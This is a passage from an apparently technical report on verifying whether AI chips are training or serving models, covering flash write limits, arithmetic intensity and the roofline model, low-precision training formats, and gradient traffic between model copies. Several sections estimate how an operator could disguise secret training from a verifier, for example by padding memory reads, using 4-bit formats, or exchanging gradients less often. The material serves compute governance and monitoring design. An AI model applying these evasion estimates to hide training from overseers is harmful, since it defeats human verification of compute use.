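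Researchers disagree about how much rewriting flash could handle, even for inference. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes flash as unsuitable for cache entries that change with every query or token, whereas *FlashAccel* stores the key-value cache in flash. *HBF Sucks?* (2026) also raises the problem of heat, which speeds up wear. Citing another design, it estimates that six flash stacks would draw close to 960 watts, possibly more than the processor.

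The operator would also keep some HBM alongside the flash, because the chip needs fast, rewritable memory for its intermediate results. Together, 512 chips with only 32 GB of HBM each could hold the Adam state of a trillion-parameter model. A write restriction would therefore work only if the verifier also limited the total amount of rewritable memory, including the servers' main memory. Slow weight writes would affect honest operators little. At the 246 GB per second that *FlashAccel* models, loading the 70B example takes under a second.

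The most extreme restriction is to build the weights into the chip. *BitROM* (2025) describes a design that stores a language model in read-only memory, which is written at the factory. Only the key-value cache needs rewritable memory. An operator could not train the built-in model further or pretrain another in the same memory, and would have to replace the chip to change models. The operator might still train a LoRA adapter in the rewritable memory, because LoRA's backward pass only reads the frozen weights.

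## Arithmetic per byte in training, prompt processing and token generation

The ratio of reads to writes differs between decode and training but is almost the same for prefill and training. A verifier could instead measure arithmetic intensity, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a chip performs per byte moved to or from HBM. Arithmetic intensity also determines whether memory or arithmetic limits a program's speed, so an operator who changes it to hide training may have to slow the training down.

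### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple formula for the highest speed a program can reach:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × intensity)

On a graph, the two limits form a slope that meets a flat top, which gives the model its name. For the H200, they meet at:

989 TFLOP/s ÷ 4.8 TB/s ≈ 206 FLOP per byte

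Below this threshold of 206 FLOP per byte, the arithmetic units spend time waiting for memory, and the work is memory-bound. At 50 FLOP per byte, for example, an H200 can do at most 240 TFLOP/s, about a quarter of its peak. Above the threshold, the work is compute-bound, and faster memory would not speed it up.

Each chip has its own threshold. Williams and colleagues calculated 4.4 FLOP per byte for AMD's Opteron X4, a server processor of their time. NVIDIA's H100 has a higher threshold than the H200 because it has the same peak speed but slower memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the H100's threshold at about 295, and *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) gives 292 for the newer B200.

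### Intensity of decode

In decode, the chip does 2 FLOP with each weight for every user it is serving. A BF16 weight takes two bytes, so the intensity is 1 FLOP per byte with one user and 64 with 64 users. If it read only weights, an H200 would reach its threshold at 206 users. *How To Scale Your Model* gives a similar figure of 240 for serving Llama 3 70B on one of Google's chips.

But the chip also has to read each user's key-value cache, and users can't share those reads. In the 70B example, eight query heads use each stored key and value, so attention does 8 FLOP per byte of cache, however many users there are. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) measured attention in a small OPT model, whose heads don't share keys and values, and found between 0.5 and 1 operations per byte from a batch of one to the largest batch tested.

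Cache reads can therefore keep decode below the threshold at any batch size. For 64 users with 8,192 tokens each, one step of the 70B example takes about 10.3 trillion FLOP and reads 313 GB, or 33 FLOP per byte. At that length, adding users cannot raise the intensity above about 60. With 1,024 tokens each, the intensity would reach the threshold of 206 at roughly 400 users.

### Intensity of prefill and training

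Prefill reads each weight once for a whole batch of tokens. Suppose the chip multiplies a table of T tokens, each a list of d numbers, by a weight table of d rows and m columns. This takes 2Tdm FLOP. If the chip moves every number once, at two bytes each, the intensity is:

1 / (1/T + 1/d + 1/m)

In the 70B example, an 8,192 by 28,672 feed-forward weight matrix gives 63 operations per byte for a batch of 64 tokens and about 3,600 for 8,192 tokens. On an H200, any batch of more than about 213 tokens is compute-bound, including a prompt of only a page or two.

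The same formula applies to training. The forward product, the input gradient and the weight gradient involve tables of the same three sizes. Each product reads two tables, writes the third and takes 2Tdm FLOP, so all three products have the same intensity. Storing each weight-gradient value in four bytes lowers that product's intensity somewhat but leaves it well above the threshold. The backward pass therefore has almost the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as the forward pass.

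Estimates for the whole model, including the intermediate results that pass through HBM, give the same picture:

| Work on the 70B example | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|
| Adam update | 0.6 |
| Decode, one user with 8,192 tokens | 1.1 |
| Decode, 64 users with 8,192 tokens each | 33 |
| Forward and backward pass on 8,192 tokens | about 2,100 |
| Prefill of 8,192 tokens | about 2,400 |

Prefill and training differ in arithmetic per byte by less than the uncertainty in the estimates of memory traffic. The Adam update does far less arithmetic per byte than the rest of training, but in a large run it is too brief to change the average much.

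### Sparse experts and smaller weights

In a mixture of experts, each expert processes only some of the tokens, which lowers the intensity. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of its 256 routed experts. According to a formula in *Inference economics of language models* (2025), a batch of 64 tokens would use about 87% of the experts if the router chose them at random. The chips have to read the weights of all those experts, but each expert processes an average of 2.3 tokens, so the intensity is about 2.3 FLOP per byte with two-byte weights.

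Giving each expert 206 tokens would take a batch of about 6,600. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) also estimates that such models need batches in the thousands to become compute-bound. In *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026), most experts of a Qwen3 model received fewer than 200 tokens from a batch of 821, while NVIDIA's A100 needed roughly 256 to 512 per expert to run efficiently.

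Sparsity lowers the intensity of training too. With 8,192 tokens, each DeepSeek-V3 expert receives 256 on average. The formula then gives about 220 FLOP per byte for the expert's weight matrices, barely above the H200's threshold. Prefill with the same number of tokens has the same intensity. A verifier who set a cut-off at 1,000 FLOP per byte after studying dense models could therefore miss the training of a sparse one.

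Smaller weights raise the arithmetic per byte of decode. Ignoring cache reads, 64 users give 128 FLOP per byte with 8-bit weights and 256 with 4-bit weights. An H200 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as BF16, so calculating in 8-bit raises the threshold from 206 to 412. The H200 has no 4-bit arithmetic, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, so a server with 4-bit weights has to convert them to a larger format first. If it then calculates in BF16, about 52 users are enough to reach the threshold of 206, ignoring the cache.

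### A test of fixed thresholds

In an appendix to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether intensity alone could identify training. They used a set of training runs in 32-bit arithmetic to define a training range on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100, and compared it with 286 configurations that were not training:

| Work | Configurations | Finding |
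|---|---|---|
| Image recognition with ResNet networks | 95 | Entered the training range as batches grew |
| Prefill with three sizes of GPT-2 | 115 | Almost matched training in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Decode with two sizes of GPT-2 | 30 | Stayed memory-bound |
| ResNet-50 and GPT-2 in other number formats | 18 | Intensity changed although the task did not |
| ResNet-50 training with only the forward pass left in | 9 | Closest to training in what it computes |
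| Image recognition with vision transformers | 19 | In the training range even with one image at a time |

Of the 286 configurations, 101 (35.3%) fell within the training range. This is strong evidence against a fixed threshold, because some programs entered the range when only the batch size changed. Moving the threshold would not help, since prefill and training fell in nearly the same range. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a monitor has to track how activity changes over time.

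Rahman and Tajdari deliberately chose difficult cases, and prefill with GPT-2 alone made up 40% of them, so the 35.3% is not a false-alarm rate for a real data centre. The boundaries of their training range also wouldn't carry over to a modern run. NVIDIA lists 67 TFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the H200, which puts the threshold at 14 FLOP per byte instead of 206. But the overlap should carry over, because the matrix products have the same shapes in any number format.

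### Why the overlap is growing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their designs converge. Decode is the easiest part of inference to identify by arithmetic intensity, but several techniques are making it more like prefill.

In speculative decoding, a fast method guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks all the guesses in one pass. The chip reads the weights and each user's cache once for all the guesses, so intensity rises with the number of guesses. If the 70B service with 64 users checks eight tokens at a time, its intensity rises from 33 to about 260 FLOP per byte, above the H200's threshold. *PAPI* (2025) studied the same effect with a 30-billion-parameter model on an A100. With eight guesses per step, the layers that use weights became compute-bound at batches above 32, although attention remained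 memory-bound.

Newer forms of attention can be compute-bound even without guessing. In DeepSeek-V3, all 128 query heads use the same compressed cache entry, which gives about 242 FLOP per byte in BF16. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) calculates that this is about 15 times as high as in a comparable model with eight groups of shared keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 also processes two tokens per step by default. According to *GQLA* (2026), this should raise the time for an attention step on NVIDIA's H800 from 2.82 to 4.61 microseconds, whereas the second token would add almost no time if memory were still the limit.

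Diffusion language models go further by not generating tokens one at a time. They start with a block of blank tokens and fill it in over several passes, each processing the whole block. A conventional model gets only one token from each reading of its weights, according to *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026). With 64 users and blocks of 32 tokens, a diffusion model would process 2,048 tokens per reading, as many as in a medium-sized prefill. But *TiDAR* (2025) reports that these models often give their best answers when they finalize only one token per pass, so it isn't clear how widely they will replace conventional ones.

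Ordinary models can also reach high arithmetic intensity when nobody is waiting for an answer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that services built for throughput use large batches because each weight loaded is then used for more tokens. A company that classifies millions of short documents overnight can process hundreds per batch, and most of the work is prefill anyway.

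### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Manufacturers now sell different hardware for prefill and decode. When one chip does both, its average intensity lies between that of prefill and that of decode, and the alternation may help a verifier recognise inference. A chip that does only prefill can stay above the threshold for days, as it would in training.

NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips for generating tokens, is the most prominent example. NVIDIA (2026) describes a system in which these chips run the feed-forward layers and experts during decode, while its general-purpose Rubin GPUs handle prefill and attention during decode. The GPUs therefore lose much of the memory-bound work that would distinguish them from training chips. *Tools For The Job* reports similar partnerships that pair Cerebras chips for decode with AMD's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips for prefill.

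The Groq chips themselves are poorly suited to training. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that a full rack has 128 GB of memory, all of it on the processors, and no HBM. That is less memory than a single H200 has, although the rack does as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 160 H200s. Holding the full Adam state of the 70B example would take nine racks. A verifier could treat such racks as low risk because they have so little memory, but would learn little from their intensity. They have no HBM traffic to measure, and their on-chip memory is so fast that the threshold is only about 8 FLOP per byte.

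The chips used for prefill remain a problem because they can also train models. NVIDIA had planned a dedicated prefill chip, Rubin CPX, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company dropped it from its roadmap because of the Groq deal.

Some trends keep the intensity of decode low. In *Sieve* (2026), the older Mixtral model had almost no memory-bound experts once a batch reached 64, but newer models still had many at larger batches. Conversations are also getting longer, which adds cache reads. Plain decode will therefore probably remain common, but a verifier can't assume that all token generation has low intensity.

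### The price of imitating decode

Low intensity is harder to explain away than high intensity because it limits how much arithmetic the chip can have done. If a chip averages 20 FLOP per byte, its FLOP per second can't exceed 20 times its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, however the operator arranges the work.

Normal training leaves most of that bandwidth unused. At 40% of peak speed and 2,100 FLOP per byte, an H200 uses about 4% of it. In principle, the operator could fill the rest with unnecessary reads and bring the intensity down to 82 FLOP per byte without slowing the training. Below that, the arithmetic has to slow down in proportion. The next table compares this with an undisguised run of the 70B example on 512 H200s, which would take 360 days at 40% of peak:

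| Intensity, FLOP per byte | Highest possible speed per chip | Arithmetic capacity left idle | Shortest time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 TFLOP/s | 90% | 4.1 years |
| 50 | 240 TFLOP/s | 76% | 1.6 years |
| 100 | 480 TFLOP/s | 51% | 360 days |

At 100 FLOP per byte, half the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle, but the operator may lose nothing because ordinary training already leaves more than half idle. At 20 FLOP per byte, the run takes at least 4.1 times as long. These figures are optimistic for the operator, because unnecessary reads would take bandwidth from useful ones and memory rarely delivers its full bandwidth. If training reached only 40% of each speed in the table, it would take about 10, 4 and 2 times as long as the undisguised run.

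Scher and Thiergart thought an operator might disguise how busy its chips are at about 20% extra cost. By this calculation, a 20% slowdown would lower training's intensity to about 69 FLOP per byte, still above the maximum of 60 for the 70B service with 8,192-token conversations. Imitating that service with 64 users, at 33 FLOP per byte, would make training at least 2.5 times slower. The verifier would need trustworthy counts of both arithmetic and memory traffic to enforce such a limit.

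A low reading is more reassuring when the cluster is small. At 20 FLOP per byte, 512 H200s can do at most 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, about a quarter of what the 70B run needs. In the same time, 4,096 chips can do up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for almost two such runs. An operator that used all of this for training would have no arithmetic left for the service it declared, so the verifier would also have to check that the service produced real answers.

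Training, prefill, speculative decoding and large offline batches can all produce high arithmetic intensity, so a high reading gives almost no information about a chip that may do any of them. It becomes useful when the operator has declared a narrower use. If the operator declares that an H200 is running plain decode on the 70B model with 8,192-token conversations, a reading of 300 FLOP per byte contradicts the declaration, because that workload can't reach 300 with any number of users.

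## Numerical precision as a fading signature

A chip's number format used to give verifiers another clue about whether it was training a model or running one. Developers trained models in 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and often compressed them to 8 or 4 bits for inference, so a chip doing nearly all its arithmetic in 8 bits was probably running a finished model. Since late 2024, developers have used 8-bit and then 4-bit formats to train large models faster, so this signature is disappearing without anyone trying to hide it.

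### How rounding erases an update

A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits and some fraction bits. The exponent sets a power of two, and the fraction places the number between that power and the next. The number 3, for example, is 1.5 × 2¹. Extra exponent bits widen the format's range, and extra fraction bits put its numbers closer together.

BF16 has seven fraction bits, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, and any increase below about 0.0039 rounds away, as the small updates to a weight of 3 did earlier. The most common FP8 format has three fraction bits, so the next number after 1 is 1.125, and any increase below 0.0625 disappears. In general, a change disappears if it is less than half the gap to the next number:

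| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Changes that round away, as a share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | below about 0.000003–0.000006% |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | below about 0.2–0.4% |
| FP8, type E4M3 | 4 | 3 | below about 3–6% |
| FP8, type E5M2 | 5 | 2 | below about 7–12% |
| FP4, type E2M1 | 2 | 1 | below about 17–25% |

Real updates are often this small. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a run in which NVIDIA lowered the learning rate from 0.00025 to 0.0000025. Adam usually changes a weight by at most about the learning rate at each step, so for a weight of 0.02 the largest typical change fell from 1.25% to 0.0125%. Rounding would erase the 1.25% change in FP8 but not in BF16, and would erase the 0.0125% change in both.

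Inference never updates the weights, so it rounds them only once and the error doesn't grow. Training rounds again at every layer and every step, and Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* explains that these errors accumulate. The usual remedy is to keep a high-precision copy of the weights, called the master weights, in the optimizer state. *ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most low-precision training still depends on this copy.

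### From 16 bits to 4

Mixed-precision training came first. In 2017, Micikevicius and colleagues computed matrix products in 16 bits and accumulated the updates in 32-bit master weights. A version with BF16 products became the standard against which developers judge shorter formats.

Eight-bit training took longer to become practical. Early methods used E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2, which has a wider range, in the backward pass. A monitor that could distinguish the two formats would have had a direct sign of training. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) identifies DeepSeek-V3 as the first known model to use E4M3 in both passes, which removed that sign.

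DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 using FP8 for all three matrix products in a layer, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) says no open-source large model had been trained in FP8 before. DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 only on two smaller models, with about 16 and 230 billion parameters, and found a loss gap below 0.25% after about a trillion tokens. It had to write its own software for the matrix products. *To FP8 and Back Again* treats this as confirmation that earlier FP8 methods had not been economical, and calls for rigorous checks on whether new ones match BF16.

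In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model using NVFP4, its version of the four-bit format FP4. Its Blackwell chips can multiply NVFP4 numbers directly. The model scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as a model trained in FP8 (62.58% against 62.62%). It did worse on coding tests, averaging 56.67 against 59.52, though NVIDIA suspected that part of the gap was noise.

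In 2026 NVIDIA used the method for its main models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a run that stayed entirely in NVFP4. NVIDIA tried switching a copy to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens, which lowered the loss but brought no lasting gain on any test. Nemotron 3 Ultra followed in June. Training its 55 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the 70B example would need for 15 trillion tokens. NVIDIA described it as the largest stable and accurate NVFP4 run it knew of.

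Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared several 4-bit recipes on smaller models. The table gives the results for their best one:

| Run | Main format | Parameters | Tokens | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | FP8 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | Below 0.25% against BF16, on two smaller models |
| NVIDIA's test model, 2025 | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Below 1% against FP8, then slightly above 1.5% |
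| Agrusa and colleagues, dense model | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Below 1.2% against BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues, mixture of experts | NVFP4 | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | Below 0.81% against BF16 |
| *Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026 | NVFP4 | 120 billion, 12 billion active | Over 20 trillion | No lasting gain on tests from switching to 8 bits |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026 | NVFP4 | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Below 0.4% on average against BF16 |

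The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is uncertain because NVIDIA did not train a full BF16 version for comparison. Instead, it took checkpoints at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. A model trained in BF16 from the start might have outperformed the NVFP4 model by more. NVIDIA also sells the chips that run NVFP4 and took part in all the 4-bit work in the table. But a verifier only needs to know whether 4-bit training produces useful models, and even a 1.5% gap would not deter an operator that wanted to train a model secretly.

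### What made four bits enough

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. A weight of 0.02 would round to zero, so NVFP4 divides each table into blocks of 16 numbers and stores a scale for each block in FP8. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, dividing by a scale of 0.005 turns it into 6 and turns 0.02 into 4, both of which FP4 can store exactly. The scale adds half a bit per number. NVFP4 also keeps one FP32 scale for the whole table.

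A single large value can make the smaller values in its block less accurate. If one of the 16 numbers is 0.6, the scale has to be 0.1, and 0.02 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero. Hadamard transforms reduce this problem by spreading each large value over its neighbours. One such transform turns the list (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The same transform turns the other list in the product, say (1, 2, 3, 4), into (5, −1, −2, 0). The product of the two lists is 8 before and after, so the transform changes the rounding but not the exact answer. NVIDIA applies Hadamard transforms only to the inputs of the weight gradient, with random sign changes. Inference can use similar transforms. QuaRot, a 2024 method that Nikdan and colleagues cite, rotates a finished model's numbers so that it can run in four bits.

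Stochastic rounding preserves, on average, small changes that would otherwise disappear. It rounds a number up or down at random, with a higher chance of reaching the nearer value. In the earlier example, where each step adds 0.001 to a BF16 weight of 3, each step has a 6.4% chance of raising the weight by a full gap of 0.0156. After a thousand steps, the weight has risen by about 1, which matches the sum of the additions. NVIDIA's recipe uses stochastic rounding for gradients and ordinary rounding for weights and activations. *Training with Fewer Bits* (2025) notes that hardware can do stochastic rounding efficiently with a pseudo-random number generator.

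NVIDIA also leaves about 15% of the linear layers in higher precision, most of them near the end of the network. When Agrusa and colleagues instead put every linear layer of their 8-billion-parameter model into NVFP4, training failed after about 300 billion tokens, even with their best recipe. Short tests can miss such problems, since the ranking of their recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

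### The same formats in inference

Inference has moved towards the same formats. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Super in NVFP4, FP8 and BF16 versions, and advertises that one 4-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra runs on three generations of its chips. The older generations have no FP4 arithmetic and must convert the weights first, so a service that stores its model in 4 bits may still do all its matrix products in 16 bits. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* names DeepSeek-V4 as a model with FP4 built into its design.

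Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to use one format for everything. Inference software generates the model's attempts, and training software computes the updates from them. The calculation assumes that both are running the same model, but different rounding gives them slightly different probabilities for each token. *FP8-RL* (2026) explains that such mismatches can make training unstable or cause it to collapse.

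Zhang (2026), in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, measured the effect with two Qwen3 models. MXFP8 is an 8-bit format in which 32 numbers share a scale. When the trainer used MXFP8, generating the attempts with the same rounded weights brought the two sets of probabilities 16% closer than generating them in BF16. Using BF16 for both training and generation was still 2.5 to 10 times more consistent. Zhang's runs lasted at most 60 steps, too short to show much about the final model's quality. But Zhang also cites a 688-billion-parameter model that collapsed when the trainer and the inference software used different 8-bit formats.

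*Jet-RL* (2026) describes a system that uses FP8 for inference, the forward pass and both matrix products of the backward pass. Other researchers favour FP16, a 16-bit format with ten fraction bits, for both training and inference. In each case the aim is to make the two match.

BF16, FP16, FP8 and FP4 are all used in both training and serving models. FP32 is too, since Blackwell's matrix units add up their results in FP32 in both cases.

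### Master weights

The master copy of the weights is the most durable trace of high precision. NVIDIA kept FP32 master weights, gradient sums and Adam averages in its 2025 test, and *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports the same practice for a small model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4.

Nikdan and colleagues found a way to remove the master weights. Their method rounds the weights to FP8 after each update and adds a multiple of the rounding error to Adam's average of the gradients, which carries the lost change into later updates. These were the results for a model with 800 million parameters:

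| Method | Final validation loss | Compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 products with master weights | 2.5306 | |
| FP8 products with master weights | 2.5343 | 0.15% higher |
| FP8 without master weights, using ECO and stochastic rounding | 2.5399 | 0.37% higher |
| FP8 without master weights, using stochastic rounding alone | 2.9471 | 16% higher |
| FP8 without master weights, using ordinary rounding | Training failed | |

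Removing the master weights thus does little harm to a small model if the optimizer corrects for the error, but a lot if it doesn't. The largest model Nikdan and colleagues pretrained this way had 2.1 billion parameters, far too few to settle whether ECO would work in a frontier run. Training needs small changes to accumulate somewhere, but an operator can also keep the precision for this without using FP32. Nikdan and colleagues mention Collage, which replaces each FP32 number with two BF16 numbers.

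A counter that separated arithmetic by format would barely register the master weights, because Adam does so little arithmetic compared with the forward and backward passes. A memory-traffic counter would record the bytes but couldn't distinguish a four-byte weight from two BF16 activations.

### Gradient sums

Developers add up gradients in FP32 because a long sum in a low-precision format stops growing. In BF16, adding 1 repeatedly gets no further than 256, because the next number the format can represent is 258 and 257 rounds back down to 256. In FP32, the same sum reaches about 16.8 million before it stops growing.

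All of the 4-bit recipes above keep FP32 gradient sums, so there is no measurement of the loss from dropping them at that scale. ECO's main experiments didn't need to sum gradients across batches because they computed each update from a single batch, but a large run would still have to combine gradients from many chips.

These sums would be hard to find with a format counter because inference also involves many FP32 additions. In the 70B example, with micro-batches of 8,192 tokens, accumulation takes about 8.6 million additions per token. During prefill of a text of the same length, the step that turns attention scores into proportions adds up about 21 million numbers per token, typically also in FP32. NVIDIA's older Hopper chips produce even more of these additions. Their matrix units keep only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products, so DeepSeek's software moves the partial sums into FP32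 after every 128 elements, and it would do so in inference as well as in training.

### Stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding is a more promising signature for a verifier. Ordinary rounding makes a smaller error on each number, so a server that uses each rounded weight as it stands gains little from rounding stochastically. But training in NVFP4 uses stochastic rounding constantly. The backward pass of the 70B example produces about 6.7 million gradient values per token at the outputs of its linear layers, and the standard recipe would round most of them stochastically.

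*Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's instruction set includes stochastic rounding as a mode of the instruction that converts between number formats. A counter for that mode could in principle reveal 4-bit training. None of the standard counters Rahman and Tajdari used records it, so a verifier would need a new one.

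But developers are already finding better methods than stochastic rounding. For gradients, Agrusa and colleagues replaced it with MS-EDEN, which combines random rotations with a correction to each block's scale. Together with a better choice of scales for the other tables in the backward pass, this gave the largest single improvement in their recipe. MS-EDEN still rounds the corrected scales stochastically, but there is only one scale for every 16 numbers, so the counter would record far fewer events without the operator losing any model quality.

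Training in FP8 avoids the need for stochastic rounding. When NVIDIA trained Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 405B on two kinds of Blackwell system, NVFP4 was 1.31 to 1.73 times as fast as FP8. An operator who switched from NVFP4 to FP8 on those chips would therefore lose 24–42% of its training speed. On an H200, which has no 4-bit arithmetic, using FP8 would not sacrifice any speed.

### Rules that depend on a format

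A treaty that limited BF16 and FP32 arithmetic but left FP8 and FP4 unrestricted, in the hope of allowing inference while preventing training, would leave most of a training run unrestricted. NVIDIA's recipe does about 85% of the linear layers in FP4, and NVIDIA suggests that the rest could use either BF16 or MXFP8. With MXFP8, the operations left in high precision are mainly attention, normalisation and the optimizer, and inference also needs attention and normalisation.

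A limit on FP32 would also have to be extremely tight to slow training much. When 512 H200s train the 70B example on batches of a million tokens, the update and the gradient sums take about 0.3 milliseconds of FP32 arithmetic per chip in a two-second step. If FP32 were a hundred times slower, these operations would lengthen the step by only about 1.4%. The limit would also slow every part of inference that uses FP32, so it would hurt honest operators at least as much as dishonest ones.

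Rules that rate chips by their speed in one format can underestimate how fast they train in another. By NVIDIA's figures, a GB200 chip is four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, and a GB300 chip six times. MIRI's proposed agreement would require registration of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. NVIDIA rates a GB300 at about 2,500 TFLOP/s in BF16, so a rule based on BF16 would count two of them as about five H100s. But NVIDIA measured 3,633 TFLOP/s per chip when training Llama 3.1 405B in NVFP4 on GB300s. At that rate, two chips would do more arithmetic than 16 H100s training in BF16 at 40% of peak speed.

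Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, as United States export controls did in 2022, only partly corrects for this. A GB200 would get the same score in BF16, FP8 and FP4, although it can train a model much faster in FP4. A GB300 would score 50% higher in FP4 than in BF16.

Peak FP4 speed has the opposite problem, because training rarely achieves the full gain. Dory1.0-4B trained only about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in BF16. In *Quartet II* (2026), a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained 85% faster on a consumer GPU. The theoretical gain was fourfold, but about 60% of the time went on operations that FP4 did not speed up, a share that should fall in larger models.

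A verifier setting an upper limit on secret training is safer overestimating than underestimating. The verifier should therefore calculate the limit from the chip's speed in the fastest format anyone has used to train a useful model, even when inferring the limit from power draw. For a GB300, that format is now FP4, and the limit is six times what the chip's BF16 rating implies.

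## Gradient exchange between chips

Shorter number formats speed up a training run, but a frontier run still needs thousands of chips. Developers usually divide the chips into groups, load a full copy of the model into each group, and give each copy a different part of the batch. The groups have to combine their gradients before each update to keep the copies identical.

If two copies of the earlier network, which has a single weight of 3, each trained on one example without communicating, their weights would become 2.6 and 3.2. The operator would then have two different networks, each trained on only half the examples. If the copies added up their gradients before updating, both weights would become 2.8.

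Copies of a finished model that serve different users have no gradients to combine, so Scher and Thiergart consider traffic between groups of chips one of the most promising ways to separate training from inference. But training requires this traffic only when a run uses several copies of the model. A run with one copy spread across many chips still has to pass activations between them, but it has no second set of gradients to add.

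### All-reduce and its volume

All-reduce combines the gradients. Each copy of the model starts with its own list of gradients and ends with the sum of all the lists. Software usually does this in two stages. Reduce-scatter gives each copy one part of the summed list, and all-gather then sends every part to all the copies. Suppose one copy has the gradients (4, 1) and another has (−2, 3). Reduce-scatter leaves the first copy with 4 − 2 = 2 and the second with 1 + 3 = 4, and all-gather gives both copies (2, 4).

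With n copies, each stage requires a copy to send all of the list except its own share:

bytes sent per copy = 2 × (n − 1)/n × size of the gradients

With many copies, the data each copy sends per step approaches twice the size of the gradients. The 70B example has 141 GB of gradients in BF16, so each copy sends up to 282 GB per step and receives as much. If a copy runs on 128 H200s and processes a million tokens per step, a step takes 8.3 seconds at 40% of peak speed, and the exchange needs about 34 GB/s in each direction.

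A larger dense model has more gradients but also takes longer per step, so its size cancels out:

bytes per second ≈ (2/3) × FLOP/s of the group / tokens per group per step

In a mixture-of-experts model, the size of the gradients grows with the total number of parameters, while the amount of arithmetic grows only with the number of active parameters. The same 128 chips would need over 1 TB/s of bandwidth to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

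### Gradients compared with text

Scher and Thiergart compared gradient traffic in training with text traffic in inference for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 128 H100s per copy of the model. They assumed that a central server adds up the gradients, so each copy sends and receives them once per step. Each copy then transfers about 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s, in each direction. This is more than the 34 GB/s above mainly because each of Meta's copies processed only 131,000 tokens per step. From Meta's inference figures, they estimated that a group of the same size could process 40,000 prompt tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, the text takes 85 KB/s, so the gradients need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

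The gap is narrower for smaller models, because they process text faster. Running the 70B example at 40% of peak speed, 128 H200s can prefill about 360,000 tokens per second. Sending those tokens takes 0.77 MB/s, about 44,000 times less than sending the gradients.

But inference servers also send each other much more than text. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each table of weights and add up their partial results twice per layer, using the same all-reduce operation as training. With eight chips, each one sends about 4.6 MB per token for the 70B example, or 104 GB/s during busy prefill, which is almost 400 times its share of the gradient traffic. Expert parallelism places experts on different chips, sends each token's activations to the chips with the experts it needs, and sends the results back. For DeepSeek-V3, this can take up to about 10 MB per token.

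Tensor and expert parallelism move data within one copy of the model, so a monitor placed between copies would not record them. The next table shows what could pass in and out of a group of 128 H200s running the 70B example:

| Traffic | Volume | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 282 GB per step, or 34 GB/s | Equal in and out | Every step |
| Users' text | Up to 0.77 MB/s | In and out | Follows demand |
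| Key-value cache | 0.33 MB per token, up to 119 GB/s | From prefill group to decode group | Follows demand |
| New model version | 141 GB | In | When the operator replaces the model |

A prefill group that passes its cache to a separate decode group can therefore send more data than a training group. But the cache goes one way, while gradients go both ways in equal amounts. Cache traffic is also less regular, because prompts vary in length and arrive at irregular times, while gradients have the same size at every step. Chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning may receive new weights every few minutes, which looks regular, but they send almost no traffic back.

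### Exchanging less

Developers have commercial reasons to reduce gradient exchange, because they want to train across distant data centres. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, building on earlier techniques for training on data from many separate devices. Each copy of the model trains alone for a fixed number of steps. The copies then average the changes in their weights, and a second optimizer applies the average to the shared model. In the single-weight example, the copies that reached 2.6 and 3.2 changed by −0.4 and +0.2. The average change is −0.1, so both would restart from 2.9 if the second optimizer simply applied it.

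Exchanging weights once every 100 steps cuts total traffic about a hundredfold, but each exchange is still as large as before. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, which also lowers peak traffic. An operator can also compress the weight changes.

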